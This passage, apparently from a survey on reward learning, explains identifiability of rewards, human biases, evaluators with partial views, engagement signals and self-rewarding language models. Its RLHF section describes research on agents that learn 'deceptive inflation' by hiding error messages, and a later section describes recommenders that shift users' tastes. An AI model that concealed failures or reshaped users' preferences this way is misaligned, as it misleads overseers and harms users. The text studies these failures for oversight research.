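This is the *logistic choice model*. A higher $\beta$ means less noise. With $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers trajectory 2 in 73 percent of comparisons must give it a return about 1 higher than trajectory 1, because $\log(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1. The model assumes the person has seen everything that happened in both trajectories.

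Only the difference between two returns enters the formula, so all possible comparisons together determine every return up to a constant. The comparisons can also test the model. If people prefer B to A 73 percent of the time, and C to B equally often, then C's return is 2 higher than A's, and people should prefer C to A 88 percent of the time. A different rate would mean the model or the assumed noise level is wrong.

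If $\beta$ is unknown, comparisons determine only the product $\beta G$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues note the same problem for demonstrations. The unknown scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but it matters if the designers want to weigh this reward against another.

Knowing all the returns still leaves some freedom in the rewards of individual steps. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step. Along a trajectory, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum is

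$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity, apart from the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach. If people also compare fragments of trajectories, including single steps and an empty fragment whose return is 0, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step.

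These results need enough data to estimate each preference rate exactly, and they depend on noise of exactly this form. Perfectly consistent answers would be less informative. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3. A person who never makes mistakes would rank them the same way if the returns were 0, 2 and 3. The difference matters when the agent must choose between the middle trajectory and a gamble with equal chances of the other two. The gamble has an average return of 1.5, so it is the better choice in the first case and the worse one in the second. Noisy answers distinguish the two cases because people confuse trajectories more often when their returns are similar.

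### The same house and a changed one

Potential shaping is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy for the house where it watched the owner. It shifts every policy's total from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that behaviour also determines how much better one policy is than another, even though it does not determine the reward. Suppose the robot starts in the hall. Under the true reward, staying there forever gives a total of 0, while walking to the kitchen and staying there gives 8. Under the alternative reward, the totals are −9.27 and −1.27, which also differ by 8.

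This agreement depends on keeping the same discount factor and the same transitions. Suppose the kitchen door jams permanently, so trying it always leaves the robot in the hall. Under the true reward, each attempt is worth −1 and achieves nothing, so the robot should stay put. Under the alternative reward, an attempt is worth −0.50 and staying put −0.93, so the robot would keep trying the door forever.

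A robot that had attached the potential to arriving in the kitchen, rather than setting off for it, would have made the right choice. But the owner never faced a jammed door, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about which version is correct. Trajectory comparisons from the old house don't help either, since none of them includes a failed attempt.

A similar problem arises when one action has several possible outcomes. Say that crossing an icy step is worth 1 if the owner gets across and −5 if they fall, which happens 10 percent of the time. The owner's choices reveal only the average, 0.4, so a reward of 0.4 for both outcomes would explain them equally well. If more ice raises the chance of a fall to 50 percent, the true average drops to −2, but the other reward function still gives 0.4. Comparisons would distinguish the two reward functions, because a trajectory includes whether the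 owner fell.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Wherever an action's transition probabilities change, for any value one picks, some reward function fits the old demonstrations and gives the action that average reward. This is a worst case, and a learner that prefers simple rewards may do better. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts leads to the best policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

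### Combining several kinds of feedback

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. Each constraint has its own feasible set:

| Feedback | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| A demonstration by an optimal expert | those for which the demonstrated policy is best |
| A demonstration by an expert who is nearly optimal | those for which the policy falls short of the best by at most a given amount |
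| A noisy comparison with a known preference rate | those whose returns give exactly that rate in the logistic model |
| A firm preference for one trajectory | those that give it at least as high a return as the other |

When an agent has several pieces of feedback, only the reward functions in every feasible set are still possible. For example, suppose a robot serves drinks, and a cup of tea is worth $x$ and a cup of coffee $y$, both between 0 and 1. The robot sees its owner make one coffee in the time it would take to make two teas. If the owner acts optimally, then $y \ge 2x$. The owner also answers many questions about single cups and prefers coffee 55 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, this means $y - x$ is about 0.2.

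The demonstration alone allows any value for coffee, and the comparisons alone allow any value for tea up to 0.8. Together they require $x + 0.2 \ge 2x$, where $x$ is the value of tea, so tea is worth at most 0.2 and coffee is worth between 0.2 and 0.4.

Now the robot has to serve one drink, and it knows that water is worth 0.25. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. If the robot happened to pick $x = 0$ and $y = 0.2$, it would serve water and could lose 0.15. They propose choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest:

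$$\min_{\text{action}} \; \max_{R \text{ in the feasible set}} \; \text{loss}(R, \text{action}).$$

Serving coffee loses at most 0.05, water 0.15 and tea 0.25, so the robot should serve coffee. It can reduce this to an expected loss of at most 0.0375 by choosing at random, serving coffee with probability 3/4 and water otherwise. If that is still too much, the robot needs more feedback. Under Kazemipour and colleagues' rule for rewards that stay hidden, the robot would serve water, because the rule maximises the lowest possible reward and water is certain to give 0.25.

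The guarantee holds only if every constraint is correct. If the owner made coffee because the tea had run out, the inequality $y \ge 2x$ may be false, which would put the true reward outside the intersection. Sometimes the constraints contradict each other and no reward function remains, which reveals a mistake. In other cases a wrong constraint only shrinks the feasible set, and the robot becomes more certain even though the set excludes the true reward.

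Combining two kinds of feedback helps most when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so feedback from a second environment may add more than another kind of feedback from the first.

A reward function that designers write can also be evidence about the true reward. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The agent then infers which true rewards would have made that choice sensible. If the designers of the boat race pictured only ordinary routes, they might have chosen the same score whether or not they wanted boats to circle a lagoon. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether they wanted this, and a cautious agent would avoid the lagoon.

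### Separating values from biases

All these inferences rely on a known connection between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to learn this connection too. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

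Suppose the owner eats biscuits every night. They may value biscuits and act sensibly, value their health and give in to temptation, or have no preference and act from habit. They may even hate biscuits and always do the opposite of what is best. Each explanation can fit everything the owner ever does, including their answers to questions, since answering is also behaviour. The logistic model has the same problem if $\beta$ can be negative, because reversing the signs of $\beta$ and of every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The robot failed in the mirrored house for the same reason.

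Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The observer can always describe the person by listing what they do in every situation and adding a short rule, such as "they want to do exactly this". Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the same behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation we would consider correct is probably longer, because it has to describe real human biases. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a bias, which they cannot get from behaviour alone.

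Daniel Kokotajlo's reply, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2019), disputes the claim that the correct explanation is more complex than its rivals. Much of the argument's practical importance depends on this claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with plausible reasons but do not prove. Even if Kokotajlo is right, the observer still needs a reason to prefer the correct explanation to rivals that are almost as simple.

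Other researchers accept the need for assumptions and look for weak ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning. They assumed either that the true reward was known for some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was larger than the gain from learning the bias.

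Known rewards on some tasks serve the same purpose here as the normalisation did for potential shaping. If the robot knows that its owner has a medical reason to avoid biscuits, then seeing the owner eat them is evidence of weak will. The robot can allow for this when it interprets the owner's other choices, provided it assumes that the same weakness affects them.

### Misreading what the person did

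*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach. They may choose an action that isn't the best for the task itself because it makes their preferences clearer to the robot.

Teaching helps only if the robot sees correctly what the person does. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that misinterprets its supervisor's action in one state as a wish to stay there, and concludes that the state is much better than it is. This mistake can be permanent. Suppose a house has two rooms, a kitchen worth 0.9 per step and a shower worth 0, and the robot can watch its owner only in the shower. The owner always leaves for the kitchen at once, but steam on the camera makes the robot record that they stayed.

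If the robot trusts its camera and assumes that the owner acts optimally, it concludes that the shower is at least as good as the kitchen. It may then stand in the shower and lose 0.9 per step forever. Watching the owner a thousand more times would not help, because it would only add more records of staying. Even a robot that suspected the camera could not tell from these records whether the owner loves the shower or the camera is misreading the owner, because both would produce the same records.

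The robot would be more likely to notice the fault if the owner were noisily optimal. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta = 1$ and an owner who considers only the next step, even someone who loved the shower would leave it at least 27 percent of the time. The robot could therefore infer from a thousand records of staying that the camera was faulty, but it still would not know what the shower was worth. By the condition on observation graphs, three views of the owner's choices would be enough to determine this if at most one were corrupt.

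## Human evaluators with partial views and biased ratings

Much of an agent's work may happen out of sight of the people who rate it, so they can misread the agent just as the robot with steam on its camera misread its owner. This matters for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers ask people to compare pairs of answers or trajectories, fit a reward to their choices, and train a model to maximise it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what this training teaches an agent when the evaluators see only part of each trajectory.

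### Believed returns

Suppose the evaluator sees a log file $o$ instead of the full trajectory $\tau$. Let $B(\tau \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to $\tau$ after reading the log. The *believed return* of the log is then

$$G_B(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

Lang and colleagues use the logistic choice model, but replace true returns with the returns the evaluator believes the trajectories had. If the learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it assigns each trajectory the return the evaluator infers from its log. If a given trajectory always produces the same log, training with unlimited comparisons then favours the policy whose logs look best to the evaluator on average.

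In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards, which adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts another 1. If the installation succeeds half the time, an evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, and that it hid a failure, for a return of −5. The believed return of that log is therefore −2.

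| What the agent does after installing the drivers | Average true return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last plan because a visible failure has a return of −4, while a hidden one appears to have a return of −2. Hiding errors would look worse than showing them only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6.

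Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. For each trajectory, they measure how far the believed return exceeds the true return (overestimation) or falls short of it (underestimation). A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its believed return are both higher than those of the truly best policy. Here the average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5.

The second failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward so that the evaluator underestimates it less. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is the best plan, with a true return of 1, but its believed return is −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has a true return and a believed return of −2.5, while hiding errors has a believed return of about −2.9. Training therefore selects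 the open attempt, which will probably fail but shows that the agent is not hiding anything. Making the evaluator more suspicious can prevent the first failure but cause the second.

At least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a suboptimal policy. A policy's average believed return equals its average true return plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If the selected policy has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

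### When modelling the beliefs is enough

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can interpret the evaluator's choices as judgements of believed returns, but this doesn't always determine the true returns. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the true return is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, returns of 31 with suppression and −9 without it would lead to the same choices, because they also average 11. An agent trained on those returns would learn to suppress errors.

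In another example, the beliefs do determine the returns. An agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a Python package. Relative to having only Python, success is worth 5 and failure −1. By default, the log records only failures, so a log with no message about NumPy can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting records successes too, but the user dislikes the long log, so success is then worth only 4.

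Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, but the evaluator assigns only a 10 percent probability to success after seeing a silent log. The evaluator then values the silent log at 0.5. On average, the default setting appears to be worth −0.25 and the verbose setting 1.5, so ordinary training leads the agent to choose the verbose setting, even though the default is actually worth 2. If the evaluator instead assigned success a 90 percent probability, they would value the silent log at 4.5, and the agent would learn not to install NumPy.

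A learner that knows about the 10 percent can correct this. It can find how much a failure lowers the return by comparing logs where the agent does nothing with logs where it tries NumPy first and fails. Adding that amount back to the value of "Python, then a visible failure" gives the value of "Python, then stop", which is 0 on this scale. The silent log's believed value of 0.5 must then be 10 percent of the value of a success, so a success is worth 5. This works because returns are sums of rewards for individual states, and the learner can infer enough of those rewards from other logs. No other log in the CUDA example separates the two kinds of success.

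Lang and colleagues proved that, in general, the returns are identifiable up to a constant exactly when every change to the rewards that alters the returns also alters the believed return of at least one log. They also tested four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. The ordinary learner chose the wrong policy in all four. The learner with the correct belief model chose the right policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck because the returns were still ambiguous.

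### When the belief model is wrong

A real learner would have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs. If, in the NumPy example, it assumed a probability of 20 percent when the correct figure was 10 percent, it would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and conclude that a quiet success was worth 2.5. The default setting would then seem worth 0.75 on average, and the agent would still choose the verbose one. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not correct the 2.5. However, Lang and colleagues prove that when nothing else is ambiguous, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

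Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, separate these two sources of error in a related problem. In their model, it is the learner that sees only part of the state. It uses an imperfect model of the environment to infer the rest and fits a reward to people's comparisons. One part of their upper bound on the reward error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. Another part comes from the imperfect model, and more comparisons do not directly reduce it.

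The learner updates its beliefs at every step, so errors can also build up along a trajectory. Zolnouri and Cayci bound this accumulation with two measures of overlap. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

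the expected belief error never exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error that a single step can add. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the factor is 2. If both overlaps are 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. An environment where past states have lasting effects will often fail this test. The result is an upper limit, so it does not show that errors must build up in such an environment, and the supporting experiments use synthetic data.

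### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible trajectory of a complex system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could infer that they meant to reward grasping.

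In this model, a vector $\lambda(\tau)$ lists how strongly each feature is really present in a trajectory, and $\epsilon(o)$ lists how strongly the evaluator believes each is present in what they see. If $w$ contains the evaluator's weights for the features, the true return and the rating are

$$G(\tau) = \lambda(\tau)\cdot w, \qquad \text{rating}(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

The learner knows both lists of features and has to work out the weights.

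In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, and four features matter: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice, so the ratings would be the same whatever weight the evaluator gave to security flaws. Adding a fifth piece, with a flaw the evaluator does notice, lets the learner infer that weight. Suppose the evaluator rates the fifth piece −2 and gives a 3 to code that looks the same except for the flaw. A flaw must then have a weight of −5. If the code rated 3 is the piece with the unnoticed flaw, the learner can conclude that its true return is also −2.

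Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the true return of every trajectory. This holds if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator perceives somewhere. The evaluator can therefore misread some cases, as long as other cases reveal the missing reward weights and the learner knows which cases the evaluator misreads.

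That last requirement is hard to meet, because the learner must recognise the flaw that the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. These features only have to *cover* the evaluator's own, meaning that they can express every combination of true returns and ratings that the evaluator's features could produce. A larger set of features is more likely to do this, but may leave more ambiguity and so require more varied ratings. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it to future work.

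### Anchoring many signals to one

People usually know more about their own satisfaction than about what an agent did in the background. However, a recommendation system mostly records their behaviour, which is an unreliable guide to satisfaction. For example, someone may reply to a post because it made them angry. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose using one trusted signal, the *anchor*, to work out what the others indicate. They applied the method to Twitter notifications sent to millions of users, with the "See less often" button as the anchor. They assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

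As a simplified example, suppose users click the button on 5 percent of all notifications and half of all notifications are unwanted, so they click it on 10 percent of the unwanted ones. If they clicked it on 2 out of 100 notifications that received a reply, about 20 of the 100 were unwanted, so a reply indicates an 80 percent chance that the user valued the notification. If they clicked it on 6 out of 100 notifications whose video they watched, the chance for a watched video is 40 percent. Designers therefore do not have to decide in advance how much a reply or a view should count.

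Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the user did.
- No other behaviour depends on it, which is reasonable if clicking the button is usually the last thing a user does.
- Once a user has clicked it, the earlier steps that led to the click add no information about value.

The method also requires a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. The diagram mattered a great deal because users often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose users click the button to request fewer on 20 percent of the unwanted notifications they open, but on only 10 percent of all unwanted notifications. If they click it on 10 out of 100 opened notifications, the 20 percent rate implies that 50 of the 100 were unwanted. Using the 10 percent rate would wrongly imply that all 100 were.

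The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. The starting assumption was 50 percent.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent, given value | Diagram without the link from opening to the button | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 0% | 32% | 84% |
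| Replied | 36% | 57% | 93% |

Most entries in the first column are zero because the calculation gave negative probabilities, which Milli and colleagues set to zero. In the second column, most behaviours seem to show that the user did not value the notification. The full diagram gives the order they expected, but they added its last link after seeing the implausible results in the second column, so getting that order is weak evidence that the final numbers are right. They suggest also checking the estimates against survey answers.

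Some of the other inputs are also guesses. To separate the effect of opening a notification from the effect of valuing it, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's picks. They warn that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, the extra clicks could be mistaken for extra value. The choice of anchor also needs evidence, because people use even a "favourite" button to bookmark a post or end a conversation, as well as to show approval.

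### Ranking videos by survey answers

A platform can also ask its users directly whether they are satisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video recommender trained on questionnaire answers and compares it with the existing system on live users. With the new recommender, more users said they were satisfied, fewer said they were dissatisfied, and watch time, time spent in the app, likes, follows and comments all rose. Sparse survey answers can therefore improve a large recommender without reducing its use. The result is weaker evidence that users were better off, because the questionnaire was both the training signal and one of the tests.

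*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a further trial aimed at reducing bias in satisfaction labels, with the questionnaire-trained system as one of its two baselines. Each of two pairs of systems ran for seven days on a small share of a video platform's traffic. Retention, watch time and interactions such as likes and comments all improved. The paper calls these satisfaction metrics, but they measure the kinds of behaviour that satisfaction surveys are meant to check, so they cannot show whether the labels became less biased.

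Survey results also depend on who answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news recommendation platform that kept its weekly surveys short by measuring each quality with a single question. Very few readers filled them in, and the platform's developers were considering offering an incentive. A low response rate can create a systematic error if satisfied readers are more likely to answer. Suppose half of 1,000 readers are satisfied, and 10 percent of the satisfied readers answer but only 2 percent of the others do. The survey will receive 50 positive answers and 10 negative ones, which makes it look as if 83 percent of readers are satisfied. Surveying more readers would not correct this error if the response rates stayed the same.

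### Calibrating three reports without the truth

Comparing several reports can sometimes show how reliable each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a platform has three yes/no reports on whether each user is satisfied: a survey answer, a support worker's judgement and a prediction from the user's behaviour. Assume that half of the users are satisfied, and that the reports make mistakes independently of each other, both among satisfied users and among dissatisfied ones.

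Let a report's *reliability* be its correlation with the truth, and call the three reliabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Because the reports are connected only through the truth, the correlation between two of them is the product of their reliabilities. If the three correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then

$$ab = 0.48, \qquad ac = 0.40, \qquad bc = 0.30.$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves $a^2$, so

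$$a = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8.$$

The other reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. If each report makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the three reports are right 90, 80 and 75 percent of the time. Two reports would not be enough, because their single correlation can't determine two unknown reliabilities.

As with the mirrored house, flipping the signs of all three reliabilities would leave the correlations unchanged, so the platform also has to know that at least one report is right more often than wrong.

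The calculation gives the wrong reliabilities when reports share a bias. Suppose some users hide their dissatisfaction from both the survey and the support worker. The two reports then make some of the same mistakes, so their correlation might rise from 0.48 to 0.60 even though each is as reliable as before. The formula now gives the survey a reliability of 0.89 and the support worker 0.67. The behavioural prediction, which does not share the bias, appears to fall from 0.5 to 0.45. A platform that weighted the reports by these figures would give more weight to the biased ones.

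A fourth independent report could reveal this problem. Without shared bias, the correlation between reports 1 and 2 times the correlation between reports 3 and 4 equals the correlation between reports 1 and 3 times the correlation between reports 2 and 4. If the fourth report has a reliability of 0.7, both products would be 0.168 without the shared bias. With it, the first product would rise to 0.21 and the second would stay the same.

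No number of reports can reveal a bias that affects all of them in this way. Suppose all three reports measure whether a user *appears* satisfied, with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and that appearance correlates only 0.5 with real satisfaction. The three correlations are still 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so the formula still gives the survey a reliability of 0.8, although its true reliability is 0.4. The platform needs separate evidence of real satisfaction, such as an anchor that users do not choose out of politeness.

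### Users who become easier to satisfy

Even perfectly accurate reports can reward the wrong behaviour if the system changes what its users want. Suppose a user of a video app gets 0.8 units of satisfaction from a day of documentaries and 0.4 from a day of short clips. After 30 days of clips, the user's tastes change, so that a day of clips gives 0.9 and a day of documentaries 0.3. The user reports their satisfaction correctly every day. The app can recommend one kind of video for the whole year.

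| How to score the year | Only documentaries | Only clips |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reported each day | 292 | 313.5 |
| The user's tastes at the start | 292 | 146 |
| The user's tastes after 30 days of clips | 109.5 | 328.5 |

An app that maximises reported satisfaction will show clips, accepting lower satisfaction in the first month to get higher satisfaction later. As in the boat race, whether this is reward corruption depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted to serve the tastes the user had before using the app, the observed reward is too high from the second month on.

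The methods described so far do not detect the problem, because the reports contain no errors. The user has seen every clip in full, and independent reports will agree that the user now enjoys them. Decoupled approval doesn't help either, since a user whose tastes have changed will also give lower ratings to the documentaries that the app did not show. Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator with a fixed reward function and no internal state that could change, so their results do not cover this case.

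Users' responses to an anchor can even change along with their tastes. Milli and colleagues recommend refitting their model as users' behaviour changes, assuming that the anchor's meaning stays the same. A user who has come to like clips will stop clicking "See less often" on them, and the refitted model will then treat clips as more valuable.

To prevent this, designers would have to choose a fixed set of preferences to judge the whole year by. They could record the user's tastes before the app influences them, and use them to score later recommendations. This removes the reward for changing the user. But early answers cover only what the user already knows, so a model would have to predict how the user's original tastes apply to unfamiliar videos. Any bias in the first survey would also become permanent.

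Judging by fixed preferences would also count against changes that people welcome. Someone who takes a French course may come to enjoy French films that once bored them. Judging the course by the student's original tastes would give it no credit for that enjoyment.

Another possible reference is what the user would have wanted without the app's influence. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but a platform can estimate the average by showing a randomly chosen group a neutral selection of videos for a month, then asking that group and the app's other users to rate the same sample. If the neutral group rates the clips 0.5 on average and the other users rate them 0.9, the recommendations account for the difference of 0.4, provided that the groups have not influenced each other and enough people in both respond. The French course would produce the same kind of difference for French films,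 so the designers would still have to decide which changes in taste to count as improvements.

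## An agent's own estimate used as its reward

All the feedback so far came from outside the agent, through a sensor, a supervisor, a test or a user. This feedback costs money, and for the hardest problems there may be nobody who can give it. Developers can instead train a language model on a *self-estimate*, the model's own judgement of how well it did. The reward can come from the model's grade for its answer, a comparison with its other answers to the same question, or its confidence while writing.

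### Why a self-estimate adds no evidence

Suppose the same model starts training in two worlds, and the right answer to a question is A in one world and B in the other. A self-estimate depends only on the question, the answer and the model, so it is the same in both worlds. Training therefore changes the model in the same way, and the model ends up favouring the same answer in both. As with the original and mirrored houses, no amount of this training can distinguish the two worlds, so the feasible set does not shrink. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of such training, calls the loop "entirely self-contained".

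The model can still improve because it has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, which is evidence about arithmetic and about what people want. If it knows how to reach the right answer but does so only some of the time, training on its own estimate may make it more reliable.

In mathematics, the question determines the right answer, so a model can sometimes find its own mistakes by calculating further. But if it wrongly believes that its designers prefer long answers to short ones, it needs evidence from them, because further calculation won't reveal the mistake.

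### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a model called Llama 2 70B on its own grades. They first gave it 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only examples whose scores ranked the answers as people had. Each round of self-grading then worked like this:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
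2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
3. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times and averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair.
5. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 percent before self-grading to 20.4 percent after two rounds. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which may have raised the win rate, because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. The gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps models use knowledge they already have.

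The model also became a slightly better judge. A version trained only on the example answers ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1 percent of the time. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7 percent, and two rounds of self-grading raised it to 81.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from human rankings. Agreement also depended on the grading instructions. With a different five-point scale, the first version agreed with people only 26.6 percent of the time.

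### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "test-time reinforcement learning", trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The program then takes 32 of the solutions, gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and updates the model with GRPO.

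A vote can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. With five independent samples, the majority is right with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

The majority vote is right 68 percent of the time if $p$ is 60 percent, but only 32 percent of the time if $p$ is 40 percent. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model already favours, right or wrong, because all the votes come from one model and not from separate observers.

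Training then builds the result of the vote into the model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse this for training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on changes to the model. If the majority answer has probability $q$, the best possible update for that round changes it to

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - q}.$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 60 percent rises to 75, 86 and then 92 percent over three updates. If that answer is wrong, the right one falls from 40 percent to 8. Actual updates raise the odds by less than this. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update raises its probability.

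This can produce large gains. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60 percent of the time and another 30 correctly 40 percent of the time, and its most common answer to each of those 30 is wrong. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its average accuracy from 54 to 70 percent without any new evidence. If the group sizes were swapped, the same training would lower accuracy from 46 to 30 percent.

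Zuo and colleagues report these changes in accuracy, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the votes worked almost as well as training it on the correct answers to the same questions. Trained models also scored higher with single answers than the starting models did with a majority vote, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. The simple calculation above rules this out because it treats each question separately. In a real model, training on one question also changes the answers to others, so later votes can improve.

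Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can still give many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten samples contain one 7, three 3s and six other numbers once each. The label is 3, so the 7 wrongly gets 0 and the 3s wrongly get 1, but the other six answers correctly get 0. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, 37 percent of the labels and 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

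The second figure is only weak evidence that the rewards were useful. The model initially solved about 13 percent of these problems, so a reward of 0 for every answer would have been right about 87 percent of the time, but the model would have learned nothing from it. When a label is wrong, every answer that gets a reward of 1 is also wrong.

### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most other writing. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the model's confidence instead. As it writes, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary $V$ a probability of coming next. For an answer of $n$ tokens, where $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, they define

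$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big).$$

This measures how far the probabilities are from equal, without using the right answer. In a vocabulary of two tokens, it is 0 when the probabilities are 50 and 50 percent, 0.51 when they are 90 and 10 percent, and 1.61 when they are 99 and 1 percent.

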